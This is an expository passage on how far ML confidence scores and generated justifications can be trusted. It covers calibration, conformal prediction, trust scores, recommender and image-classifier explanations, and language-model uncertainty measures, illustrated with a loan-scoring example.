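Measurements on medical images from 2026 are similar. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two classifiers of brain tumours on MRI scans were underconfident, with an ECE of about 7%. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, reduced this to 2% or less. The same temperature would raise our applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.97. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compared models trained in the usual way with models trained by a method meant to represent uncertainty. The usual models had a higher ECE before temperature scaling (7.7 to 8.5%, against 5.1 to 6.0%) but a lower one afterwards (2.5 to 3.1%, against 3.9 to 4.4%). A low ECE before scaling is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model.

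How well calibrated a model is depends on the data. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports results for a method that adjusts an image classifier while it is in use. With the same underlying model, the expected calibration error was 1.79% on photographs of pets and 15.10% on photographs of textures. A lender should therefore test the score on its own applicants, because a supplier's figure from another country's borrowers is little help.

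### Groups and individual people

Suppose a lender compares its scores with actual repayments and finds that 160 of the 200 applicants who scored 0.80 repaid. Of the 100 with permanent jobs, 95 repaid, and of the 100 with temporary jobs, 65 did. The score is perfectly calibrated for the 200 together, but it is 15 percentage points too low for applicants with permanent jobs and 15 points too high for those with temporary jobs.

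The lender could split the applicants by type of job, but each group could be split again, and no rule determines where to stop. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses doctors' estimate that the actress Angelina Jolie had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. If the doctors had placed her in a different category, they would have given her a different number. Höltgen argues that every probability depends in this way on a choice about which facts to use, and that calibration shows how many events in a set will happen but not which ones.

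Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that even better testing can't establish that a score is right for each individual without some assumption about the data, as long as the test is unlikely to include the same case twice. Each loan applicant, for example, appears once and either repays or doesn't. If 80 out of 100 repay, the records look the same whether each had an 80% chance of repaying or 80 were certain to repay and 20 were certain to default.

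Scores that are accurate for a group of predictions can be far off for individual ones. Gao and colleagues generated artificial documents so that they could calculate each one's true probability of belonging to a topic, then trained a logistic regression on them. Its scores were almost perfectly calibrated but far from the individual documents' true probabilities.

Gao and colleagues also give the best defence of acting on a calibrated score. Suppose a lender loses *a* when it approves someone who defaults and *b* when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it knew each applicant's true probability of repaying, it would minimise its expected losses by approving those with a probability of at least *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a default costs four times as much as a missed loan, the cut-off is 0.80. Gao and colleagues prove that if a calibrated score is the only information available, the lender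 should use it exactly as it would use the true probability.

This condition matters because a loan officer who can see that an applicant has a permanent job knows more than the score. In the example above, she should expect repayment with 95% probability, not 80%. The cost of a wrong prediction must also be about the same for every applicant. If two of ten applicants with a score of 0.80 default, the score was right, but the lender may still lose money if those two took out the largest loans. Höltgen requires predictions to be calibrated separately on each set of cases that matter equally to the person deciding.

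A calibrated confidence score of 80% gives a lender, which makes thousands of loans and cares about the overall results, a better reason to believe a prediction than it gives an applicant, who applies once.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A score also depends on which model the lender chose. Lindsay and Lindsay (2005), in *Effective Confidence Region Prediction Using Probability Forecasters*, tested two classifiers on patients with abdominal pain from an Edinburgh hospital, each with one of nine diagnoses. The first was *naive Bayes*, which combines evidence from the symptoms as if they were independent. When symptoms tend to occur together, it counts much the same evidence several times, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. The second classifier based its scores on the 13 most similar past patients.

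For one patient whose true diagnosis was "non-specific abdominal pain", naive Bayes gave that diagnosis a probability of 0.03 and appendicitis 0.969. The nearest-neighbour model also chose appendicitis, but gave it 0.53 and the true diagnosis 0.425. A doctor who saw 0.53 and 0.425 would have kept both possibilities in mind, whereas 0.969 looks like a reason to operate.

Overall, naive Bayes was wrong for 29.31% of patients and the nearest-neighbour model for 30.86%. A hospital that chose between them by accuracy alone would have chosen naive Bayes, whose probabilities were much less reliable.

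In *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2017) describe training a model twice on the same data with the same settings. Some predictions flipped because training involves random choices. The flipped cases had scores near 0.5, which suggests treating such scores with caution and trusting those further from 0.5.

That rule turned out to be unreliable. Krstajic and colleagues trained a random forest to classify chemical compounds, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different training example each time. One compound originally scored 0.70, but its scores in the retrained models ranged from 0.42 to 0.752, so at least one model reversed the prediction. Another compound's original score was closer to 0.5, at 0.60, yet it was more stable, ranging only from 0.54 to 0.67. Such contradictions were not rare in their data. Some of the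 variation probably came from the randomness of the forests rather than the missing examples, but users of a single model would not see either source of variation in its score.

### Ignorance and unfamiliar cases

Krstajic and colleagues point out that a score of 0.5 can mean either that a model has equally strong evidence on both sides or that the case is so unlike the training data that the model has no evidence either way. A person would answer "fifty-fifty" in the first case and "don't know" in the second. Baan and colleagues raise the same problem for models with many classes, where equal probabilities for every answer could mean that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

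In Model C, for example, a loan applicant with a 0 for both features gets a score of 0.50 because nothing contributes to the logit. In a model with weights of 5 and −5, an applicant with a 1 for both also gets 0.50, because two strong contributions cancel. More information about the applicant might settle the first case. In the second, the lender already has strong evidence and needs to find out why it conflicts. The lender could tell the two cases apart from the feature contributions, but not from the score alone.

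Unfamiliar cases often get scores far from 0.5. In a logistic regression with a positive weight on income in dollars, the logit keeps growing with income, so an applicant who earns fifty times more than anyone in the training data gets a score close to 1. A softmax classifier also has to divide 100% among the classes it was trained on, even if the image shows something else entirely.

Hekler and colleagues tested six image models on 97 altered or unusually difficult versions of a standard collection of photographs, including blurred and noisy ones. As the images got worse, accuracy fell more than confidence did. The older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer models did better, partly because they started out underconfident, so the same change brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

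Temperature scaling did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. The temperature was fitted on ordinary images, so it corrected for how a model behaves on those. For EVA, one of the newer models, this meant raising its confidence, and on the two most severe levels of distortion the corrected scores had an ECE 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than the uncorrected ones. A lender that corrected its scores during a boom could have the same problem in a recession, and a loan officer who saw a score of 90% could not tell from the score that anything had changed.

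### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Even a score that matches the outcomes of the people in question can be a bad reason to act. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including one that having asthma lowers the risk of death.

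Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk therefore matched the records, but following it would have meant sending some of the most vulnerable patients home without the treatment they needed.

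Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the patients with asthma died when treated in intensive care and 25% would have died at home. A model that reports a 5% risk for them is perfectly calibrated, but its score predicts how many will die if doctors treat them as before. The hospital needed to know how many would die if it sent them home, and its records contained hardly any patients with asthma who had been sent home. Splitting the patients into groups doesn't expose this problem, because the score is calibrated within the asthma group, unlike the score in the example of permanent and temporary jobs.

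The researchers found the problem because someone could read the rule and knew enough medicine to object. They decided against a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern, and perhaps others like it, in a form nobody could read. The case is a good and often cited argument for explanations, but the rule alone did not reveal the error. Finding it also took knowledge of how the hospitals had treated their patients, which was not in the model.

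### Prediction sets

Lenders can also convey a prediction's reliability with *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels instead of a probability. The method guarantees how often the set contains the true label. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) starts with a *nonconformity measure*, which scores how unusual a case looks compared with earlier ones. The procedure tries each possible label on the new case and keeps the label unless it would make the case one of the most unusual.

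Suppose a lender has a trained model and 19 past loans that it did not use for training. A simple nonconformity measure is 1 minus the probability the model gave the label. For the most unusual of the 19 loans, the model gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.40, so the nonconformity is 0.60. For a 95% prediction set, the lender keeps every label that would not make the new applicant more unusual than all 19 loans, that is, every label with a probability of at least 0.40. Our applicant, with 0.90 for "will repay" and 0.10 for "will not repay", gets a set containing only "will repay". An applicant with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels.

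The guarantee holds if the loans are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Each of the 20 loans, including the new one with its true label, then has the same chance of being the most unusual, so the chance that it is the new one is at most 1 in 20. The set leaves out the true label only when that happens, so it contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

This argument works even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated. Shafer and Vovk stress that the guarantee holds for any nonconformity measure and any distribution of the data. But a poor model's prediction sets will be large. A set that always contains both "will repay" and "will not repay" is never wrong, but it doesn't help the user tell which outcome to expect.

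Building sets directly from a model's probabilities is riskier. Lindsay and Lindsay tried this by discarding the least likely diagnoses while their probabilities added up to less than 5%. For the patient with the false diagnosis of appendicitis, the naive Bayes set contained only appendicitis, because the model gave it a probability of 96.9%. Across all the patients, the naive Bayes sets left out the true diagnosis 18% of the time. The nearest-neighbour sets were a little larger, averaging about 2.1 diagnoses rather than 1.4, and included the true diagnosis at a rate much closer to 95%.

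As with calibration, the 95% in conformal prediction describes the procedure over many cases, not the set in front of the user. Sometimes the user can see that it doesn't apply to a particular set. A set with both labels is certain to be correct. If the model had given the true label 0.70 for the most unusual of the 19 loans, the applicant with 0.55 and 0.45 would have got an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. Shafer and Vovk make this point in a heading, "Confidence says less than probability." The guarantee also lapses if new applicants stop resembling the old ones, because the loans are then no longer exchangeable.

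### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, take a different approach and compare the new case with the training data. Their procedure first removes outliers, the training examples in each class that have few close neighbours. It then computes

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

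Each distance runs from the new case to the closest remaining example. Suppose the classifier predicts that an applicant will repay. If her distance is 2 from the nearest borrower who repaid and 6 from the nearest who defaulted, her trust score is 6/2, or 3. If the distances are reversed, her score is 0.33, which is a warning that she looks more like the borrowers who defaulted.

The guarantee concerns the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the best classifier anyone could build from the same features. Given enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with this ideal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even when the two agree, the prediction can be wrong. If half of the applicants with a certain profile default for reasons the features don't record, the ideal classifier will often be wrong about them too. Jiang and colleagues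 therefore claim only that the score can detect unreasonable decisions, not errors in general.

On five small benchmark datasets, with three types of classifier, the trust score was consistently better than the model's own confidence at picking out correct and incorrect predictions. Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination in this way for a two-class model, because it doesn't change the ranking of cases. The advantage shrank as the classifiers became more accurate. On image collections the trust score helped little or not at all, and Jiang and colleagues call the result for the 100-class collection essentially negative. Distances between cases are less informative when each case has thousands of features, so the method suits a lender with a few dozen columns of data better than a hospital with X-rays.

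A trust score of 3 is not a probability, so a user needs past results to know how often predictions with that score are right. Trust scores can also be ambiguous in much the same way as a probability of 0.5. An applicant gets a score of 1.1 whether they are far from every past borrower, at distances of 50 and 55, or between two nearby groups, at distances of 10 and 11.

The trust score needs only the predicted label from the classifier. Jiang and colleagues sometimes measured distances between a network's internal values, but the basic method uses the features of the cases. Models A and B both predict that our applicant will repay, so her trust score is the same for both if it is calculated from the same past borrowers, whether the prediction came from her income or her postcode.

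## Justifications that cite evidence or a track record

A trust score, like a confidence score, is only a number. The lender could also tell the loan officer how often the model has been right before, cite a fact about the applicant that supports the prediction, or list the features that raised her score. These justifications differ in how closely they reflect the model's decision process. Models that work differently can have the same track record. A supporting fact may or may not have influenced the prediction. A list of feature contributions has to come from the model itself or a good approximation of it.

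### Past performance and outside evidence

MovieLens, a website that recommends films, uses *collaborative filtering*. It finds a user's "neighbours", people whose past ratings resemble hers, and predicts her rating of a film from theirs. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl proposed that such a system could justify a recommendation without revealing how it works. It could report its past performance, for example that its predictions have been correct for this user 80% of the time. It could also cite evidence it hadn't used. MovieLens predicted from ratings alone, but it could still point out that a film had one of the user's favourite actors in it.

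A record of 80% accuracy is a reason to follow MovieLens's recommendations in general. But MovieLens would show the same 80% beside every film, so the figure doesn't help the user tell which recommendations are more likely to be right.

Outside evidence varies from film to film, and it can corroborate the prediction because the recommender didn't use it. Its weakness is that the website can select only favorable facts. If the website looks for support only after choosing what to recommend, it will often find some, since many films have an award, a good review or a popular actor. The user doesn't see the facts that would have counted against the film.

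Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 displays. They asked 78 MovieLens users to imagine a free evening and a film that MovieLens had recommended. Each user saw 21 recommendations, each with a different display, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go. Some of the average ratings were:

| Rank | What the display contained | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, grouped into good and bad | 5.25 |
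| 2 | Past performance | 5.19 |
| 6 | A favourite actor or actress | 4.92 |
| 7 | The system's confidence, as a percentage | 4.71 |
| 8 | Awards the film had won | 4.67 |
| 11 and 12 | No supporting information (two versions) | 4.53 and 4.51 |
| 13 | The system's confidence, in another format | 4.51 |
| 17 | Recommendations by film critics | 4.21 |
| 21 | Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

Past performance came second, well ahead of both displays of confidence. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, by Biran and McKeown, summarises the result as model confidence scoring lower than no justification. This is true of only one of the two confidence displays, which scored at most 0.02 points lower.

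The ratings measure persuasion, because users said whether they would go to a film and nobody checked whether they would have enjoyed it. A display that made every film sound good would therefore have scored very well.

### When the most persuasive display misleads

Bilgic and Mooney tested justifications in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), with 34 people and 53 book recommendations. Each person first rated a recommended book from 1 to 5 after seeing only a justification, without the title or author. They then read about the book and rated it again. On this view, a good justification leads people to the rating they would give when better informed.

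Bilgic and Mooney compared three justifications for book recommendations. The first was a bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, the kind of display that had ranked first at MovieLens. The second listed words from the book's description that matched the person's tastes, and the third listed the person's own ratings that had most influenced the recommendation.

When people saw only the chart of neighbours' ratings, they gave the books an average of 4.49. After reading about the books, they gave them 3.75, so the chart had led them to overrate the books by 0.74 points. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.02, so the chart was essentially no help in judging which of the books they would prefer. With the keywords or the earlier ratings, the average was 3.75, the same as the informed average, and the correlations were 0.34 for the keywords and 0.23 for the earlier ratings.

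These correlations are low, and an average error of zero doesn't mean that individual ratings were accurate. For both displays, the errors had a standard deviation of more than a point, so overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Reading about a book is also an imperfect substitute for reading it. But unlike the MovieLens experiment, the comparison measured persuasion separately from accuracy, and the most persuasive display led to the least accurate ratings.

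A likely reason is that the system recommended books because the neighbours liked them, so nearly every chart would look favourable whether or not this particular reader would like the book. The chart was accurate and close to what the recommender computed. So a justification can be accurate, and even partly explain the prediction, but still mislead the person who relies on it.

### True sentences about a picture

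Some systems generate text that cites evidence for their predictions. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents one that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence beginning with "because". The paper distinguishes *introspection*, which describes how a model determined its output, from *justification*, which describes how the visible evidence fits the output. For a picture of a western grebe, a kind of waterbird, an introspective explanation might cite the high activation of a certain filter in the network, while a justification might cite the bird's red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because people without a background in computer vision may find it more useful.

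An image classifier, which was 84% accurate, extracts features from the photograph and predicts the species. A second network takes the features and the predicted species and writes the sentence one word at a time. It was trained on photographs of 200 North American bird species. People had written five sentences describing the bird in each photograph, without trying to say why it belonged to its species.

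Copying such descriptions would teach the network to write sentences that fit the picture but also fit other birds. "A white bird with grey wings" is true of many species. During training, Hendricks and colleagues therefore also had the network write sentences of its own and rewarded each sentence by

reward = p(correct species | sentence)

A separate text classifier calculated this probability from the sentence, without the picture. A sentence received a high reward if it mentioned a feature that set the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye, which a Laysan albatross lacks.

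Neither part of the training rewards the network for describing how the image classifier reached its label. The network receives the classifier's features, but it can use them differently than the classifier does.

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 3. A version that received only the name of the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, was second, at 2.92. The small difference suggests that a justification generated without the photograph can seem almost as good to an expert as one based on it.

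Hendricks and colleagues also deliberately gave the writing network the wrong species. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, the network justified the label by describing a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the photograph. Because the network writes its justification to fit the label it is given, a fluent justification is weak evidence that the label is right.

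Even a false reason gives the user something to check. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that systems of this kind may mention attributes typical of a species without evidence for them in the image. To address this, their system writes 100 candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and uses another model to find each phrase in the image. A "phrase-critic" then scores how well each sentence matches the image. They trained it partly on sentences with one attribute altered, such as "yellow belly" changed to "yellow beak".

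This makes the sentence more accurate, but a true sentence may still describe something that had no influence on the classification. *Waterbirds*, a dataset used to study shortcuts, shows how this could happen. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its makers cut birds out of the same collection of photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, which include grebes, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background.

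Suppose an image classifier labels a grebe on a lake "waterbird", and a sentence-writing network adds that the bird has a long white neck and a red eye. A user can confirm both facts and may take them for the reason, but the classifier may have used only the lake. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a test that replaces the water with a land background from the same dataset and leaves every pixel of the bird unchanged. If the label changes to "landbird", the background caused the change. The sentence about the neck and eye can't explain it, because it is true of both pictures.

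*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a related test on 1,000 Waterbirds images. It hid the foreground, essentially the bird, and ran the model on what remained. In the group that, by the dataset's usual numbering, contains waterbirds on water, the model was still right 97.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full pictures. For landbirds on water it was right only 30.3% of the time. The model could also use the bird, since its average accuracy was 84.1% with the background hidden. For most of the waterbirds on water, then, a true remark about the bird would name evidence that the model could use but did not need. (The mask came from the model's own preprocessing, so it may have left a few bird pixels in the background.)

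In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) tried to show users when a model's justification cites different evidence from what the model attended to when it answered. Their system answers a question about a photograph and then justifies the answer in writing. It uses one attention map, a weighting of the regions of the picture, to answer and another to write the justification. When asked what a person was doing, it correctly answered "skiing" with its attention on the skis and legs. The map for the justification highlighted different evidence mentioned in the text, such as the snowy hill. A user can see this difference by comparing the maps.

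This is unsurprising given the training data. For one task, Park and colleagues showed people a photograph and its correct label and asked them to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..". The network learned to produce the reasons people give, without any information from them about how it makes its own decisions.

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) point out that earlier methods often describe what is visible rather than what led to the prediction. One of them explained the label "cat" with the word "cushions" because cushions took up much of the picture. Their newer method, TEXTER, starts from the classifier instead. It identifies the six internal units of the network that contributed most to the label, generates an image that activates them strongly, and matches this image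 with short descriptions. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the generated images kept the relevant information by running the classifiers on them. One standard network assigned 92% of the images the original label. A transformer, which is a different type of network, did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when they added a step that separates its internal features. TEXTER is therefore much closer to an explanation than the bird sentences are. But it chooses its words from a list of about 130 candidates, which language models compile using the predicted class. If a classifier relies on something missing from the list, TEXTER can only return the nearest description on it.

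### Rules from a different model

A justification can also take the form of a rule, like those of old expert systems, even if the model that made the prediction has no rules. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) uses neural networks to predict the remaining steps of a case, such as whether a company will approve or reject a purchase request. At each point where the process can branch, a set of decision trees trained on past cases adjusts the network's probabilities. Because that set is too complicated to read, a single small decision tree approximates it and gives the user a rule.

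In one example, the system predicted that a request would be approved after two rejections. It cited a rule with conditions on the department, the budget status and the amount, all of which the request met. The rule came from the small tree, not from the network. However, the network had predicted the budget status and the amount of 6,046.76 along with the next steps, so the rule was partly supported by values that were not yet facts about the request.

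Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma counted how often every condition of the rule was met, excluding cases where the network's choice conflicted with the trees. The share ranged from 0.17 to 0.93, depending on the data and the model. It was highest for hospital records of patients with sepsis, at 0.71 to 0.93, but using the trees made the predictions on those records worse. For one network, the similarity between the predicted and actual steps fell from 0.327 to 0.129, where 1 means identical. A prediction can therefore satisfy every condition of its rule even when the system as a whole predicts badly.

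### Biran and McKeown's method

Biran and McKeown generate their plain-language justifications from the model's feature contributions. Their method applies to linear classifiers, including logistic regression. It calculates two numbers for each feature, assigns the feature a role, and turns the roles into text.

One number is the *effect*, which is their term for a feature's contribution to the logit:

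effect of feature i = θᵢ × xᵢ

Here θᵢ is the coefficient, or weight, for the predicted class and xᵢ is the value for this case. The other number is the *importance*, the effect that the feature would have in an average member of the class:

importance of feature i = θᵢ × (average of xᵢ in training cases of that class)

Comparing them shows whether the feature contributed as much as it usually does. Biran and McKeown sort both numbers into high positive, low and high negative, which gives nine combinations:

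| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High positive importance | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| Low importance | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| High negative importance | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

The text leaves out negligible features but includes missing evidence, because a prediction made without its usual support may deserve suspicion or may have unusually strong support elsewhere. Biran and McKeown say that earlier work on explanation often ignored missing evidence. A list of contributions would also omit it, because such a list would not include a feature that contributed nothing.

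To decide what counts as high, the method finds the smallest group of features with positive importance that accounts for more than 75% of the total. It sets the cut-off halfway between the least important feature in the group and the most important one outside it. It does the same separately for features with negative importance, and uses the same cut-offs for effects.

Suppose a lender's logistic regression uses four features. Income and savings are in tens of thousands of dollars, and the intercept is −2.

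| Feature | Coefficient | Average among borrowers who repaid | Importance | Applicant's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Years in current job | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The importances add up to 4.0. Income accounts for half of that, and income and years in the job together account for 87.5%, so these two form the group. The cut-off is 0.9, halfway between 1.5 and 0.3. The applicant's income is normal evidence because both its importance and its effect are above 0.9. Her new job is missing evidence, her savings are exceptional evidence, and her time at her address is negligible. The effects add up to 4.2, and subtracting 2 for the intercept gives a logit of 2.2, which corresponds to the score of 0.90.

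The program writes the text from templates, with five paraphrases for each of the eight remaining roles. One template for normal evidence is "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". The program may also add a sentence from Wikipedia that defines a feature, and connect sentences with phrases such as "in addition". The loan officer would read that our applicant's income is typical of people who repay, that her savings support the prediction unusually strongly, and that support from her employment history is missing. The officer might then ask where the savings came from, or call the new employer.

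The text also partly explains the prediction. The program would cite income for model A, which uses only income, and the postcode for model B, so the loan officer could distinguish the two models even though both report 0.90. Miller's wording of the definition allows a justification to do this, and here justification and explanation differ only in degree.

The text only partly explains the prediction because it leaves out the coefficients and effect sizes, so an effect of 2 and an effect of 20 would both be described as high. The loan officer can't tell from it that the applicant's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.55 without the savings. Only the effect describes the model's decision. The model never compares the applicant with the average borrower who repaid, so describing her savings as "exceptional" only gives the user context, and the Wikipedia sentences play no part in the model.

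Biran and McKeown also acknowledge that if a model spreads the same evidence over several correlated features, each may have a low weight, and the text may omit important evidence. For a neural network, the method first needs a linear approximation such as LIME's, and any errors in the approximation carry over to the text.

### Does a justification improve decisions?

Biran and McKeown tested their method on share prices. A logistic regression with 23 features predicted whether each stock in the S&P 500 index would be higher or lower after ten business days. They used its predictions from 7 July 2016 for 487 companies, whose names they hid. Thirty-three people recruited online, with no special experience of investing or machine learning, answered 1,948 questions. For each company, they saw the prediction and decided whether to buy the stock or avoid it. The two who made the most virtual money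 received a bonus.

Each prediction had four versions: with no justification, with a chart of the main features' effects, with the generated text, and with both. Accuracy here is the share of decisions that matched the stock's actual movement. Precision is the share of purchased stocks that rose, recall is the share of rising stocks that people bought, and F1 combines the two.

| | None | Chart | Text | Both |
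|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Accuracy | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Recall | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Precision | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| F1 | 24.35% | 34.01% | 33.61% | 38.25% |
| Financial return | 1.71% | 2.1% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

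Biran and McKeown report that every type of justification significantly improved accuracy compared with none. They also report that the chart and text together were significantly better than the chart alone, but they found no significant difference between the chart and the text. They conclude that justifications help people decide correctly whether to accept a prediction, and they interpret the lower agreement with the model as a sign that people had learned enough to overrule it in some cases.

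But an accuracy of 32% is strange for a choice between two options, since random guessing would give about 50%. The other rows of the table suggest why. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses only its published figures.

Let b be the share of the stocks shown that rose, R the recall and P the precision. Correct purchases make up R × b of all answers, and all purchases together R × b / P. Every other correct answer is a stock that fell and that people avoided. Adding up the correct answers gives

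accuracy = 1 − b × (1 − 2R + R / P)

With no justification, R is 0.1551, P is 0.5657 and the accuracy is 0.2385. The expression in brackets is then 0.964, so b is 0.7615 / 0.964, or 79.0%. The other three columns also give 79.0%, which is good evidence that the paper used this formula to calculate its figures. People did badly mainly because they bought so few stocks when 79% of them rose. Someone who bought every stock would have been right 79% of the time.

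Once b is known, it is possible to calculate how often people bought and how accurate they would have been if they had bought equally often but picked stocks at random:

| | None | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were "buy" | 21.7% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Accuracy of random purchases at that rate | 33.6% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 38.9% |
| Actual accuracy | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

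With both kinds of justification, people bought about 31% of the time instead of 22%. Because 79% of all the stocks rose, this increase in buying would have raised accuracy by 5.3 points even if the extra purchases had been random. Accuracy actually rose by 8.3 points, and the remaining 3 points reflect better choices. The choices were still poor, since only 68% of the stocks people bought with both justifications rose. In a falling market, the same increase in buying would have lowered accuracy.

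Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Biran and McKeown give the model's own accuracy as 58.5%. If that applies to the predictions in the experiment, people who agreed with 85.22% of them must have been right at least 43.7% of the time, because disagreeing with the other 14.8% could lower their accuracy by at most 14.8 points. The table lists 23.85%. The agreement figure also conflicts with Biran and McKeown's statement that the model's predictions were split about evenly between rising and falling. People who bought only 21.7% of the stocks could agree with the model that often only if it predicted a rise for at most 36.4% of them. Either the agreement figure measures something else or the table contains an error, so even the 3 points are uncertain.

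The experiment is better evidence that people like justifications than that they benefit from them. The share who said the information helped rose from 46% to 84%, but the stocks they bought still rose less often than the stocks they avoided. As with the books, asking people whether a justification helped them does not show whether it improved their judgment.

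## Confidence and reasons given by language models

Biran and McKeown needed a program with templates to turn a prediction into a written justification. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can write its own justification. If a lender gives it a loan application and asks whether the applicant will repay, it can answer "yes, 90%" and add three sentences about her income. Because the number and the sentences come from the same model that made the prediction, a user may think they explain how it reached the answer.

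A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. It divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a logit for every token it could write next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process gives several ways to get a confidence score for an answer.

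### Four kinds of confidence

The most direct score is the probability of the answer's tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, each given the ones before it, yields the probability that the model would write exactly this answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show how this differs from confidence in what the answer means. The table treats their two scenarios as two models:

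| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "It's Paris" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Rome" | 0.4 | 0 |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Paris, in any wording | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Two models can both give the word "Paris" a probability of 0.5, even though one of them has only split its probability between two wordings of the same answer. Such a split can make a wrong answer the most probable. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although they mean the same thing. If each gets 0.3 and the wrong answer "telephone" gets 0.4, "telephone" ranks first even though the right meaning has 0.6 in total. Long answers also score lower, because each token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about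 0.36.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which another language model or a smaller specialised model decides. They then calculate the *semantic entropy*:

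SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. For the two models in the table, it is 0.94 and 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. But agreement measures only how stable an answer is. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such consistent errors. The method can also raise false alarms. In one case, it counted "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

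A model can also judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues showed a model a question and its proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as the score and called it P(True). Because the model chooses between two labels, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer.

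P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a text being true, regardless of who wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and right answers were easier to tell from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an AUC of 0.698, barely better than entropy calculated without regard to meaning.

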